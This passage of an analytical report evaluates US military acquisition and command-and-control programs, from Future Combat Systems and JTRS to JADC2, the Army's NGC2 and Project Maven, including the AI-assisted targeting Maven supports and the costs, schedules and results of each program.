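Army generals disputed GAO's March 2009 report, including its claim of a $21 billion cost increase (Lopez 2009, *GAO report mischaracterizes Army efforts on FCS*, Army News Service). The Pentagon, however, agreed with GAO's recommendations. The Army had a fair point that GAO was judging an unusual program by rules written for ordinary ones. But GAO's main complaint was that nobody had shown that the concept worked, and only a demonstration could answer that.

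On April 6, 2009, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates announced that he was canceling the vehicles and restructuring the rest. The formal order ending FCS followed on June 23. Gates gave several reasons:

- The vehicle design left significant questions unanswered.
- The Army was relying on information to make up for thin armor, which did not fit what it had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan.
- The plan had no role for the heavily armored trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion.
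- The contract's fee structure was "very unattractive."

Unlike the others, the point about armor would have applied even if the engineers had delivered everything on time. RAND agreed, finding that no intelligence the Army could then achieve would have replaced physical protection. The Army had claimed that the brigade would dominate every kind of conflict, so roadside bombs were a fair test even if it had designed FCS to fight other armies.

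By RAND's count, the Army had spent about $14 billion and had no FCS brigade. It planned to give infantry brigades equipment left over from FCS: the missile box, ground sensors, a small drone, a small robot, a radio and a kit for connecting them. By 2012 only a few of these were still in development. The Army also started a Ground Combat Vehicle program and separate network projects, which GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2011) reviewed. The Army ended the vehicle program in 2014.

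Some less visible parts of FCS lasted longer. The Army had set up a unit at Fort Bliss, Texas, where soldiers tried out FCS equipment and suggested changes. GAO and RAND both thought the unit valuable, and both approved of designing a brigade as a whole. RAND called the Army's intent "largely correct." The Army paid for RAND's study, which might explain some of its generosity, but GAO had no such tie and also wanted to keep designing the brigade as a whole while splitting the work into smaller programs.

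### The radio that was supposed to connect it

The Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS, pronounced "jitters") began in 1997, when the military was using 25 families of radios, most of which could not communicate with each other. Software would set the signal a JTRS radio sent and received, so a soldier could switch from one service's network to another by loading a different program. Anyone could add features later, as on a personal computer.

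*The Joint Tactical Radio System* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2012) describes what went wrong with the program. The Pentagon wrote one open software standard and let each service manage development of its own radios, assuming that the standard would keep them compatible and that the remaining technology would be easy to get. The technology was harder to get than expected, and the estimated development cost rose from $3.5 billion to more than $6 billion by 2008. In 2005 Congress had made the Pentagon put a single office in charge. That office cut the scope, and the program ran better afterward.

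In the summer of 2011, soldiers tried the radio for ground vehicles, the one FCS had needed most, in a large field exercise. The Army had planned the event as a formal operational test but downgraded it because the radio was doing so badly. DOT&E's *Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS) Ground Mobile Radio (GMR)* reported that the radio ran for an average of 125 hours between serious failures, against a requirement of 466. Its range was so short that contractors put up 100-foot towers for the companies using it, although the network was meant to be mobile. Commanders found the radio not useful for combat.

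The Pentagon canceled the Ground Mobile Radio that October. The official reason was "growth in unit procurement costs," according to a memo by Frank Kendall, then the acting acquisition chief, quoted in Inside Defense. Unit costs grew partly because the services had cut the number of radios they wanted, which spread the development bill over fewer radios. But they would presumably have cut fewer if the radio had worked. The Army then held a competition among radios that companies had already developed, according to Bertuca (2011), in *Army Changes JTRS Strategy After Termination Of Ground Mobile Radio*.

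In 2012 the Pentagon closed the JTRS office. Nextgov's *Pentagon shutters Joint Tactical Radio System program office* (2012) reported that the program had cost $15 billion over 15 years and failed to deliver radios to the battlefield. That total is hard to compare with the $6 billion, which covered only development up to 2008. The claim of failure is also slightly too harsh, since Gansler and colleagues found that some other versions had entered production. The most successful part was the software standard, which commercial makers of software-based radios adopted, so the Pentagon can now buy from them much of what it had tried to develop itself.

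### DCGS-A

The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) was meant to do for intelligence analysts what FCS was meant to do for soldiers. The Army had separate systems for drone video, intercepted communications, informants' reports and other intelligence. DCGS-A was to replace them with one system that let an analyst search everything together and draw the connections on a map.

In 2012 the Army's own test command judged the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) not effective, not suitable and not survivable, so it failed all three criteria of an operational test. The Army removed the part that handled top-secret data, and that December the Pentagon approved the reduced version for wide use. A later version did better in a 2015 trial. Meanwhile, some units in Afghanistan had been asking for software from Palantir, then a young company, because they found it easier to use.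 The Army often refused. Its defenders argued that Palantir's product did only part of the job and did not share data well with other systems, which was a reasonable concern because they were trying to solve that problem.

Press estimates of the spending reached several billion dollars by 2016, but they are hard to check because they count different things. That year Palantir sued over the Army's plan to have a contractor develop the next version. A federal court ruled that the Army had broken the law by not properly considering whether it could buy a commercial product. In 2018 the Army picked Palantir and Raytheon to compete for work worth up to $876 million, and Palantir won the first large order in 2019.

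### Scores

The table omits network-centric warfare because it is a theory with no budget or deadline. Strategic Computing was a research program, so scoring it beside equipment meant for soldiers to carry is a little unfair. The scores for effect in war are the least certain because two of the programs delivered little that anyone could use in war.

| Program | Scope | Schedule | Cost | Use | Effect in war |
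|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igloo White | About half: the Laos part only | Nearly met | Unclear; $1 billion was the estimate for both parts | Heavy, until 1972 | Disputed; many trucks still got through |
| Strategic Computing | Missed its main goal, met some smaller ones | Missed for the vehicle and the pilot's assistant | About $1 billion, with no clear overrun | Some planning software | Small, possibly valuable in 1991 |
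| Future Combat Systems | Missed: no brigade | Nearly five years late on paper, then canceled | Badly missed; $14 billion spent | Almost none | None |
| Joint Tactical Radio System | Missed for vehicles, partly met elsewhere | Missed | Badly missed | Little by 2012 | No good evidence |
| DCGS-A | Partly met | Missed | Several billion dollars, no firm baseline | Wide, but some units wanted a rival | Unclear |

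## Joint All-Domain Command and Control since 2019

JADC2 is more ambitious than Future Combat Systems because it covers every service instead of one kind of Army brigade. It is also harder to cancel, because it started with only a set of goals, while the Army program that Robert Gates ended had a lead contractor, a list of vehicles and a budget. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers from all the services, approved JADC2's goals in July 2019. In January 2020 the deputy secretary of defense created a cross-functional team, with members from across the department, to coordinate the work.

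### From slogan to concept

Officials first described the goal as connecting every sensor to every shooter. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) gives an example in which an aircraft spots a threat and automatically sends the data to an aircraft carrier's group, whose commander orders ships to strike. Meeting the goal would have required the services to make this work for any sensor and any weapon. A senior Air Force official later told GAO that people now mostly consider the idea unrealistic and unhelpful.

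The cross-functional team later described JADC2 more loosely. In briefings from 2020 to 2024, it called JADC2 a "warfighting function," the ability to sense, make sense and act across all domains, and "the art and science of decision-making." The team also said JADC2 was not a program with a set cost and schedule, a concept with a single end state, or "primarily sensor-to-shooter," which had been the original idea.

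There was a reasonable case for making JADC2 a concept. The services already owned most of the sensors and weapons, so much of the work would be modifying equipment in hundreds of separate programs, which no single contract could cover. A concept can in principle guide all their budgets at once, but only if the people spending the money can tell which purchases fit. The team did not settle what JADC2 systems should be able to do until October 2024. Its list has twelve functions, such as tracking a target continuously, proposing courses of action and sharing data with allies. Service officials supported the list, and GAO thought it was a clearer target than any before it.

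In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined," the military's word for working with allies, to the name, so the official abbreviation is now CJADC2. Margie Palmieri, then the deputy head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said the department wanted to signal that it always fights alongside allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*).

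### What the services built

Each service began its part of JADC2 before a common plan existed. The Air Force set the first requirements for its Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) in 2018, three years before the Secretary of Defense issued a JADC2 strategy.

By 2022 ABMS had two main projects. One was to develop a communications system for KC-46 tankers that would let F-35 fighters pass data to command centers on the ground. The Air Force had planned to connect the F-22 as well, which would have helped with the old problem that the two fighters cannot easily exchange data. It dropped that plan, partly because it expected to rely less on the F-22 in the future. Trouble with the F-35 link delayed the first two prototypes by almost a year.

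The other project, Cloud-Based Command and Control, would combine military and commercial air defense data for NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian command that defends North American airspace. The Air Force promised a first version by September 2023, but in January of that year it still had not decided what that version would do. Because of this, its cost estimators warned that their estimate of $338.4 million through fiscal 2025 was uncertain.

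That month GAO reported that the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to ABMS without delivering any new capability. The Air Force had just reorganized the program's management for the third time since 2018. NORAD received the cloud software later in 2023, and the Air Force has since expanded it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The software does roughly the job that SAGE did, for the same mission. This project probably reached its users first because it had one mission and one main customer.

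The Air Force has since expanded the task again. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that its command-and-control office has taken over more than 50 programs, which it wants to combine into a single battle network. For fiscal 2026 the service requested more than $1 billion for ABMS, nearly twice what it requested the year before. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the office, said its field had a record of "too much talk and not enough action," in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says*.

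The office is also testing AI that suggests which weapon to use against a target. In one experiment, only some of the suggested courses of action were viable, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*. A wargame in Las Vegas in May 2026 combined several such tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* described the results as a significant improvement, but a wargame with developers on hand is a much easier setting than an operational test.

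The Army's contribution began as a series of experiments called Project Convergence. In 2020 the Army tried out its own AI tools for analyzing sensor data. Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force systems joined in 2021, and the plan for autumn 2022 included more than 250 technologies from all the services and several allies. Officials said the purpose was to find shortfalls. An event of that size is a good way to discover which systems can't exchange data, but probably a poor way to find out how well any one of them works. The Army later started NGC2, the battlefield network it now intends to give all its divisions.

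The Navy keeps most of Project Overmatch, its part of JADC2, secret. The project aims to give ships and Marine units common infrastructure and software, and to make it easier for them to work with Army and Air Force weapons. In 2022 Navy officials told GAO that they were addressing the Navy's own gaps for the time being. Too little information is public to judge whether Overmatch has succeeded.

One part of the effort, the Joint Fires Network, came from a combatant command instead of a service. Indo-Pacific Command worked on it with the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The network shows headquarters a shared picture of targets and lets them plan strikes with weapons from different services. It is probably the closest thing to what was originally promised. Blumenstein's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* reports that on October 1, 2025, the Air Force opened an office to run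 it, which gave it a permanent owner after a handover that took months.

### The experiments and the "minimum viable capability"

The Global Information Dominance Experiments have produced the clearest results. Northern Command ran the early ones, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office revived the series in 2023. About every 90 days, the office brings commands and software developers together to work on a particular mission or region, using live data on the commands' everyday networks. Much of the work has relied on the Maven Smart System. Each event builds on the last, and the developers offer whatever works to the commands afterward. Twelve events had taken place by the time of GAO's 2025 audit.

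These events are better designed than staged demonstrations because the users keep the product. They produced Central Command's supply-planning tool and its reported tenfold increase in targets. But nearly all the evidence of success comes from participants.

In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks announced that "the minimum viable capability for CJADC2 is real and ready now." She called it extremely reliable, with little delay, but declined for security reasons to say where it was or what it was for (Demarest 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). In software development, "minimum viable" describes the smallest set of features worth giving to real users. Hicks credited the experiments, so the capability was probably a group of applications that joined a few data sources for one or more headquarters. That would be useful, though a small part of what the Pentagon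 had promised in 2019. The meaning of "minimum" is also unclear because the cross-functional team did not finish its list of functions until eight months later.

### What the auditors found

After a fifteen-month audit, GAO reported in January 2023 that the Pentagon had not yet identified which existing systems would contribute to JADC2 or what new ones it needed, and that it had no overall cost estimate or schedule. Yet in August 2022 the JADC2 team's documents listed almost all its critical tasks as on schedule. This was possible because many of those tasks were to write standards, reviews and roadmaps.

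Officials also disagreed about whether the cross-functional team had enough power. Members of four of its working groups told GAO that the services did not have to follow the team's recommendations. The chair replied that the team could take disputes to senior officials who controlled budgets, and that its real problem was a shortage of staff. Both accounts could be true, because a small team can appeal a few big disputes without being able to police hundreds of purchases.

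For its April 2025 audit, which took more than two years, GAO interviewed officials from all eleven combatant commands, which would have to use JADC2 in a war. Several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to it. Indo-Pacific Command wanted guidance on which efforts to prioritize because there were so many approaches to the same problems. The JADC2 team had issued a strategy, an implementation plan, technical designs and several other documents, but Air Force officials and some of the commands said these had not changed how they thought about command and control. GAO concluded that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investments or tracking progress.

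It also found that organizations running experiments often recorded their lessons but did not share them widely, so others risked solving the same problems again.

Secrecy rules were among the largest obstacles. Each service can classify its own data, but it can't authorize the transfers between classification levels that JADC2 needs. Officials described a database that was critical to cooperation among the United States, Britain and Australia but carried a label barring all foreigners from seeing it. The United States also can't put Australia and Japan on the same network unless they have agreed to share data with each other, even if it has an agreement with each. JADC2's leaders told GAO that solving problems like these was beyond their purview.

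The lack of a framework had practical consequences, because commands that wanted to help did not know what to build. Still, a framework would not by itself have connected anything, and the XVIII Airborne Corps made progress without one. GAO tends to judge programs by whether they have good plans. It made three recommendations, and its website still listed all of them as open in July 2026.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (July 2025) covers only information sharing with allies, one of the five lines of effort in the JADC2 plan. Combatant commands have many separate networks for this, often one for each partner or group. The Air Force is developing a single replacement, SABRE, which will protect each piece of data individually so that different allies can use the same network without seeing everything on it.

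The inspector general found progress, but also that the Air Force had not defined what SABRE must do to reach full capability. Program staff said that such software would probably never have a clear finishing point, which is reasonable because developers can keep improving it indefinitely. Without a definition, though, the evaluators could not determine how much SABRE would help. The program has since replaced "full operational capability" with "minimum viable capability release," which the Air Force agreed to define. The Pentagon also lacked common rules for labeling data, which the network needs to restrict each ally to the data it is allowed to see.

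### The Army's bet on NGC2

NGC2 is now the largest part of JADC2 with public budget figures. The Army requested about $4 billion for it in fiscal 2027, which makes it the service's biggest modernization project, according to The Washington Times (2026).

For nearly a year, Anduril, a young defense technology firm, and Lockheed Martin built rival software for the Army, Anduril for the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin for the 25th. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer. The Army also wanted two divisions working in sync by the end of the year, according to *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026).

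The big test of NGC2 came in July at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. On July 29 the Army announced that the system was ready to scale across the force, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). A general in charge of one of the testing units called it "ready, but not done." *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that some of the hardware overheated and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Soldiers were also handling a new set of drones that were not connected to NGC2. The unconnected drones seem to be the more serious problem, although the heat got more attention, because the network's purpose is to connect things. Better cases and fans can presumably fix the overheating.

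GAO published its own audit three weeks later. It compared the Army's plans with how leading companies develop products and approved of much of what it saw, including the frequent trials with soldiers and the willingness to change requirements. But the Army's goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps with all four layers by the end of fiscal 2032 was only tentative. The Army had no detailed schedule of which units would get the network in which year, and no estimate of the network's total lifetime cost.

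The deadline looks tight. Army officials told GAO that a year's spending would cover about two divisions or corps. The 4th Infantry Division was to have the full set by the July test, and the Army plans to equip or re-equip three more units in fiscal 2027. If it then equips two a year, it will reach 14 of the 15 by the deadline. Senior officials once had a much bolder goal of spreading NGC2 across the active force within 30 months, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Scale NGC2 Across The Force Within Next 30 Months*. The Army's current 30-month plan covers replacing old equipment in only two of the four layers.

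GAO identified about $3.3 billion in the fiscal 2026 request. Nearly 90 percent was for computing equipment, radios and satellite links, and about 4 percent, or $140 million, was for the common data layer. The Army put the full set of equipment for the 4th Infantry Division at more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, not counting the four corps or upkeep. Army budget staff had found just over $11 billion in planned future spending that could move to NGC2, which leaves little for anything else.

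The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations but said the Army had already dealt with much of the problem. The Army now had a schedule naming units by year, and the question was "no longer a limiting factor," according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. The Army also had a cost estimate, which its analysts were still validating. The projections assume that NGC2 "remains fully resourced," but Congress votes the money only one year at a time.

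The Army has since begun replacing old equipment, and in September III Armored Corps, in Texas, started turning in WIN-T, the network whose delays had troubled Future Combat Systems. The corps is first getting two layers of NGC2, the computing infrastructure and the radio and satellite links, followed later by the data and applications, according to Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. In October Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The first $162.8 million is for bringing the data layer to I Corps, whose four divisions may be thousands of miles apart in a Pacific war. The units that tested NGC2 had more than a year to learn it, and the Army's program chief says later units may have less time.

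### Who runs JADC2 now, and what it costs

The cross-functional team was still the formal governing body when GAO described it in 2025. The Joint Staff and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office each provided one chair. That office is now under the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, and it seems to be gaining influence over JADC2 because it runs Maven. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September.

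According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), Colonel Molly Solsbury took over as Maven's program director in the summer, and Pentagon leaders have floated an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office. The office would combine Maven with a data-sharing system for frontline units and make the combined system JADC2's program of record. A Pentagon official did not directly answer DefenseScoop's question about how far integration had progressed across the combatant commands.

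If the new office goes ahead, JADC2 will finally have a manager with a budget, at least for the software that joint headquarters use. The services would presumably keep their own networks. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* contrasts the present arrangement with Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, where it is clear who must deliver on time and on budget. *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026) reports that the Joint Staff was still briefing Army engineers on JADC2 as a "data-centric framework" in June 2026.

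Planned spending on the joint software is growing very fast. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on it in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026, then asked for more than $2 billion for 2027, mostly for Maven. It plans to request over $1.9 billion a year through 2031. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) quotes budget officials as writing that the increase would take the software beyond "fragmented deployments," a fairly frank description of the first seven years.

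There is still no reliable total for JADC2 spending. For fiscal 2026, the requests for ABMS and NGC2 and the planned spending on joint software come to more than $4.5 billion, excluding the Navy. The Pentagon's figure for all of JADC2 in fiscal 2025 was $1.4 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from what was counted, because the Army budget lines that now make up NGC2 already held about $2.1 billion in 2025, more than the Pentagon's total for all the services.

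### Scores

| Part | Scope | Schedule | Cost | Use | Effect in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADC2 as a whole | Missed: original goal dropped, progress on the new one unmeasured | No deadline | No baseline | Patchy | Unclear |
| ABMS | Partly met: air defense software fielded, F-22 link dropped | F-35 link prototypes almost a year late | Nearly $600 million before the first delivery | NORAD uses the cloud software | No public evidence |
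| NGC2 | Early: one division with the full set, two layers reaching a corps | Goal of 2032, probably tight | No published life-cycle estimate | Mostly test units so far | None yet |
| Project Overmatch | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Joint experiments | Modest goals, largely met | Roughly on schedule | No clear figure | Several commands kept the tools | More targets by Central Command's count, accuracy unknown |

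These scores make JADC2 look better than it should next to Future Combat Systems, because that program had a promised date and a cost estimate to miss. The fairest criticism of JADC2 is about scope, because officials made a clear promise and then gave it up. They argue that the promise was silly and that the twelve functions are a better goal, and they may well be right. But they took five years to agree on those functions, and the services were spending money the whole time.

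NGC2 is the part that outsiders will soon be able to judge. The Army plans to equip I Corps and the 7th Infantry Division, and return to the 25th, by the end of September 2027. If any of those units still lacks its data and applications by then, the 2032 goal will be in doubt.

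## Project Maven, from drone video to the Maven Smart System

The software now at the center of JADC2 grew out of a separate effort, Project Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 with a team of 12 people, only to help intelligence analysts get through drone video. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the resulting platform, the Maven Smart System. Anyone who expects the next integrated programs to fall short has to explain why this one spread so widely.

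### Labeling objects in drone video

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In one case described in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed using computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, asked for a demonstration. A startup trained a model on unclassified drone video for $120,000, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration persuaded Work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project.

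Cukor ran the new team and made modest promises in public. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* describes a talk he gave in the summer of 2017. He said the software would look for 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State, and he hoped it would eventually let one analyst do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon."

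Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book, that Cukor and his backers privately meant from the start to use AI for targeting. She told The Wire China that for several years people avoided the word "targeting" even in internal discussions. Maven belonged to the intelligence side of the Pentagon, while targeting belonged to operations, and the team did not want the project to fail before it had really begun. So Maven's record against its promises is good partly because the team promised little.

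The team met its first deadline. In December 2017 analysts supporting special operations troops began using the software on video from small ScanEagle drones. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) put the site in the Middle East, but Manson's book puts it in Somalia. The software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week and six updates. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of Middle Eastern video, and the new site had more scrub, fewer buildings and some animals that weren't in that video.

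Manson found that the operators the software was meant to help thought it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them find some uses for it, and during one live raid it flagged a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

That finding and the 80 percent figure could both be correct. Suppose a video contains 100 objects, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also draws boxes around 100 rocks and goats. It has found 80 percent of the objects, yet 56 percent of its detections are wrong. An official reporting to Congress would probably quote the 80 percent, but the 56 percent matters more to an analyst who has to dismiss the false detections.

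Better data would have helped, but it was hard to get. The military had stored years of drone video, but much of it was in a form the team could not use, so the team had to persuade other organizations to let it collect more. Volunteers from the services labeled the images at first, but they were inconsistent, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms then took over the work, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

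The team also struggled to judge the software because nobody had measured how accurate the human analysts were. In one later comparison, analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Maven's defenders reply that software can search areas far too large for any analyst and leave a person to check what it finds, which is a good argument as long as that person has enough time.

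Accuracy also fell sharply when the software moved somewhere new. Models that worked in the desert fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022 they fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They could not recognize tanks in snow, or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage. Scores recovered only after the team collected satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and the companies retrained their models. These figures describe particular models in particular places, so they are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in 2026. They do suggest that accuracy will be worst in the first days of use in any new place, including at the start of many wars.

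### Google leaves

In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites. That same year, Google's employees learned that their company was working on it. Many protested, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The dispute was a public embarrassment but did limited damage to the video software. Google's models stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A startup called Xnor.ai then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. By then the Maven team had other suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon.

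The larger effect of Google's withdrawal was on who built the interface. Cukor wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, in which an officer could click on a white dot and get the coordinates for a strike, and he had hoped that Google would make it. When Google dropped out, he pitched the idea to Palantir, whose data software he had helped bring to Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir was not especially interested in AI at the time and preferred processing data to making maps. It competed with a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, among others, but its prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System.

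Maven could lose a famous supplier and continue because the team had split the work among many companies. The Army did not have that option when Boeing was managing Future Combat Systems. The Pentagon faced a similar problem in 2026, when a dispute over usage limits led it to plan to move its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

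### How an artillery exercise changed the job

The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven. Cukor wanted a unit that would act on the intelligence, and he found one in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters. The corps has since made good progress on integration without much help from the JADC2 team. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told it to become "the Army's first AI-enabled corps," according to MeriTalk (2024). That order led to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first was a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters, and the corps now holds three of the exercises a year, according to the Department of War.

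*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the best account of how the exercises worked. Soldiers practiced the whole chain, from finding possible targets and ruling out the unlawful ones to choosing a unit to fire. They began with simple simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Every 90 days the corps set new goals, companies built something, soldiers tried it, and the companies fixed what had gone wrong.

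The arrangement was unusual. The contract let the corps set goals instead of fixed requirements, so it could change direction without starting again. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought companies in quickly and dropped those that did not work out, and sometimes two companies took on the same task. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. Engineers sat beside the soldiers, who noticed when a change in the weather made the software less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times the soldiers switched the algorithms off. Kurilla judged progress by whether targeting had become more efficient, not by whether the software had reached its planned milestones.

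Labeling objects eventually became only a small part of what the platform did. It gave artillery staff satellite data they could not easily get before. It also put most of the kill chain on one screen, passing each target from the analyst to the commander, then to the firing unit, and back to an analyst who checked the damage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes targeting demonstrations in which an operator picks a detected object, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and gives the order. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

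With the change, some of the money and technology meant for intelligence analysis went to the artillery instead, and intelligence officials were not pleased.

CSET's most quoted finding is that the corps, with a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which was supported by more than 2,000 staff. This is impressive, but the comparison makes Maven look better than it should. The 2003 staff were fighting a war, while the corps was shooting at practice targets in an exercise it had designed. The count of 20 also excludes the engineers and the people who run the satellites and data feeds. The 2003 effort is a better standard for speed than for accuracy, because its urgent strikes on Iraqi leaders, some of them within minutes, missed their intended targets.

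Other claims about speed have the same weakness. In 2025 the head of the NGA said that Maven had cut one unit's time from detection to attack from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobbying group, says the time to pass targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute. Both are probably right that targeting got faster.

The war in Ukraine was a harder test. The corps sent troops to Europe within 48 hours of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Once the team had retrained the models, the corps regularly passed "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a phrase officials chose so that the United States would not seem to be picking targets. It passed 70 on some days and 267 on its best day. Ukraine could then hit many of them with American guided rockets. The corps had a real user with an urgent need who could see at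 once whether the information was good, which few exercises can offer.

### Split between agencies

While the corps was becoming Maven's heaviest user, the Pentagon was dividing up the project, which had belonged to the under secretary of defense for intelligence. In 2022 the NGA took over the computer vision, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the text functions and paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses. That October an official blamed Congress for obstructing the handover (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Two years later the NGA's part was a program of record, but the corps' version of the platform still had no guaranteed long-term funding. Some companies worked on that version at a loss or before signing a contract, so the government's spending understates what it cost to build.

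Maven's funding became more secure as demand grew. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record and that the AI office take sole charge of the platform within 30 days. In November, on President Trump's orders, the Pentagon renamed the office the SIO. Outside experts asked it to share more with the public, as its predecessor had (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

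### 100,000 users

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026. In September, after the start of the war with Iran, which the military calls Operation Epic Fury, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said it had more than 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The war may have had less to do with the growth in users than Mazol implied. CSIS reports a little over 20,000 users in May 2025. The number therefore grew by up to 150 percent in the eight months before January 2026 and by more than 100 percent in the eight months after, so Maven was already spreading very fast in peacetime. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, which fits these figures reasonably well.

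It is less clear what counts as a user. Since October 1, the Marine Corps has told units at every level to give Maven accounts to anyone authorized to have one, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). This rule will raise the number of accounts whether or not Marines find the software useful. DCGS-A, the Army's intelligence system, was also widely used while some units were asking for an alternative.

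Still, much of the demand looks genuine. At first, units asked for Maven rather than being told to take it. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). According to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*, staff now also use it for logistics, readiness and budgeting. NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

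### 13,000 targets

Stanley credits Maven with helping the United States strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, which he described as "using AI at scale." American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, including a school in Minab. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Manson's book gives different numbers, which journalists and researchers have repeated widely. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that large language models raised it to 5,000. The language models arrived in late 2024, when the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. They help staff search the detections, draw up lists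 of targets and compare options, but they don't spot objects in video.

Other sources describe the figures differently. GZERO Media (2026) gives 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of targets the system could "process" in a day, and CSIS treats them as increases in targeting speed. The difference matters because the original wording doesn't fit the war with Iran. At 5,000 targets a day, the United States would have hit 13,000 in less than three days, but it averaged about 340 a day. The supply of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets presumably set the limit, and Maven can do little about the first two.

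So the figures probably measure how many possible targets the staff can review in a day, including some they will reject. The Army has a related goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which counts both choosing and dismissing targets. An officer described the work to Manson as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." At the Army's target rate, each member of a 20-person cell would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds, if each decision took only one person.

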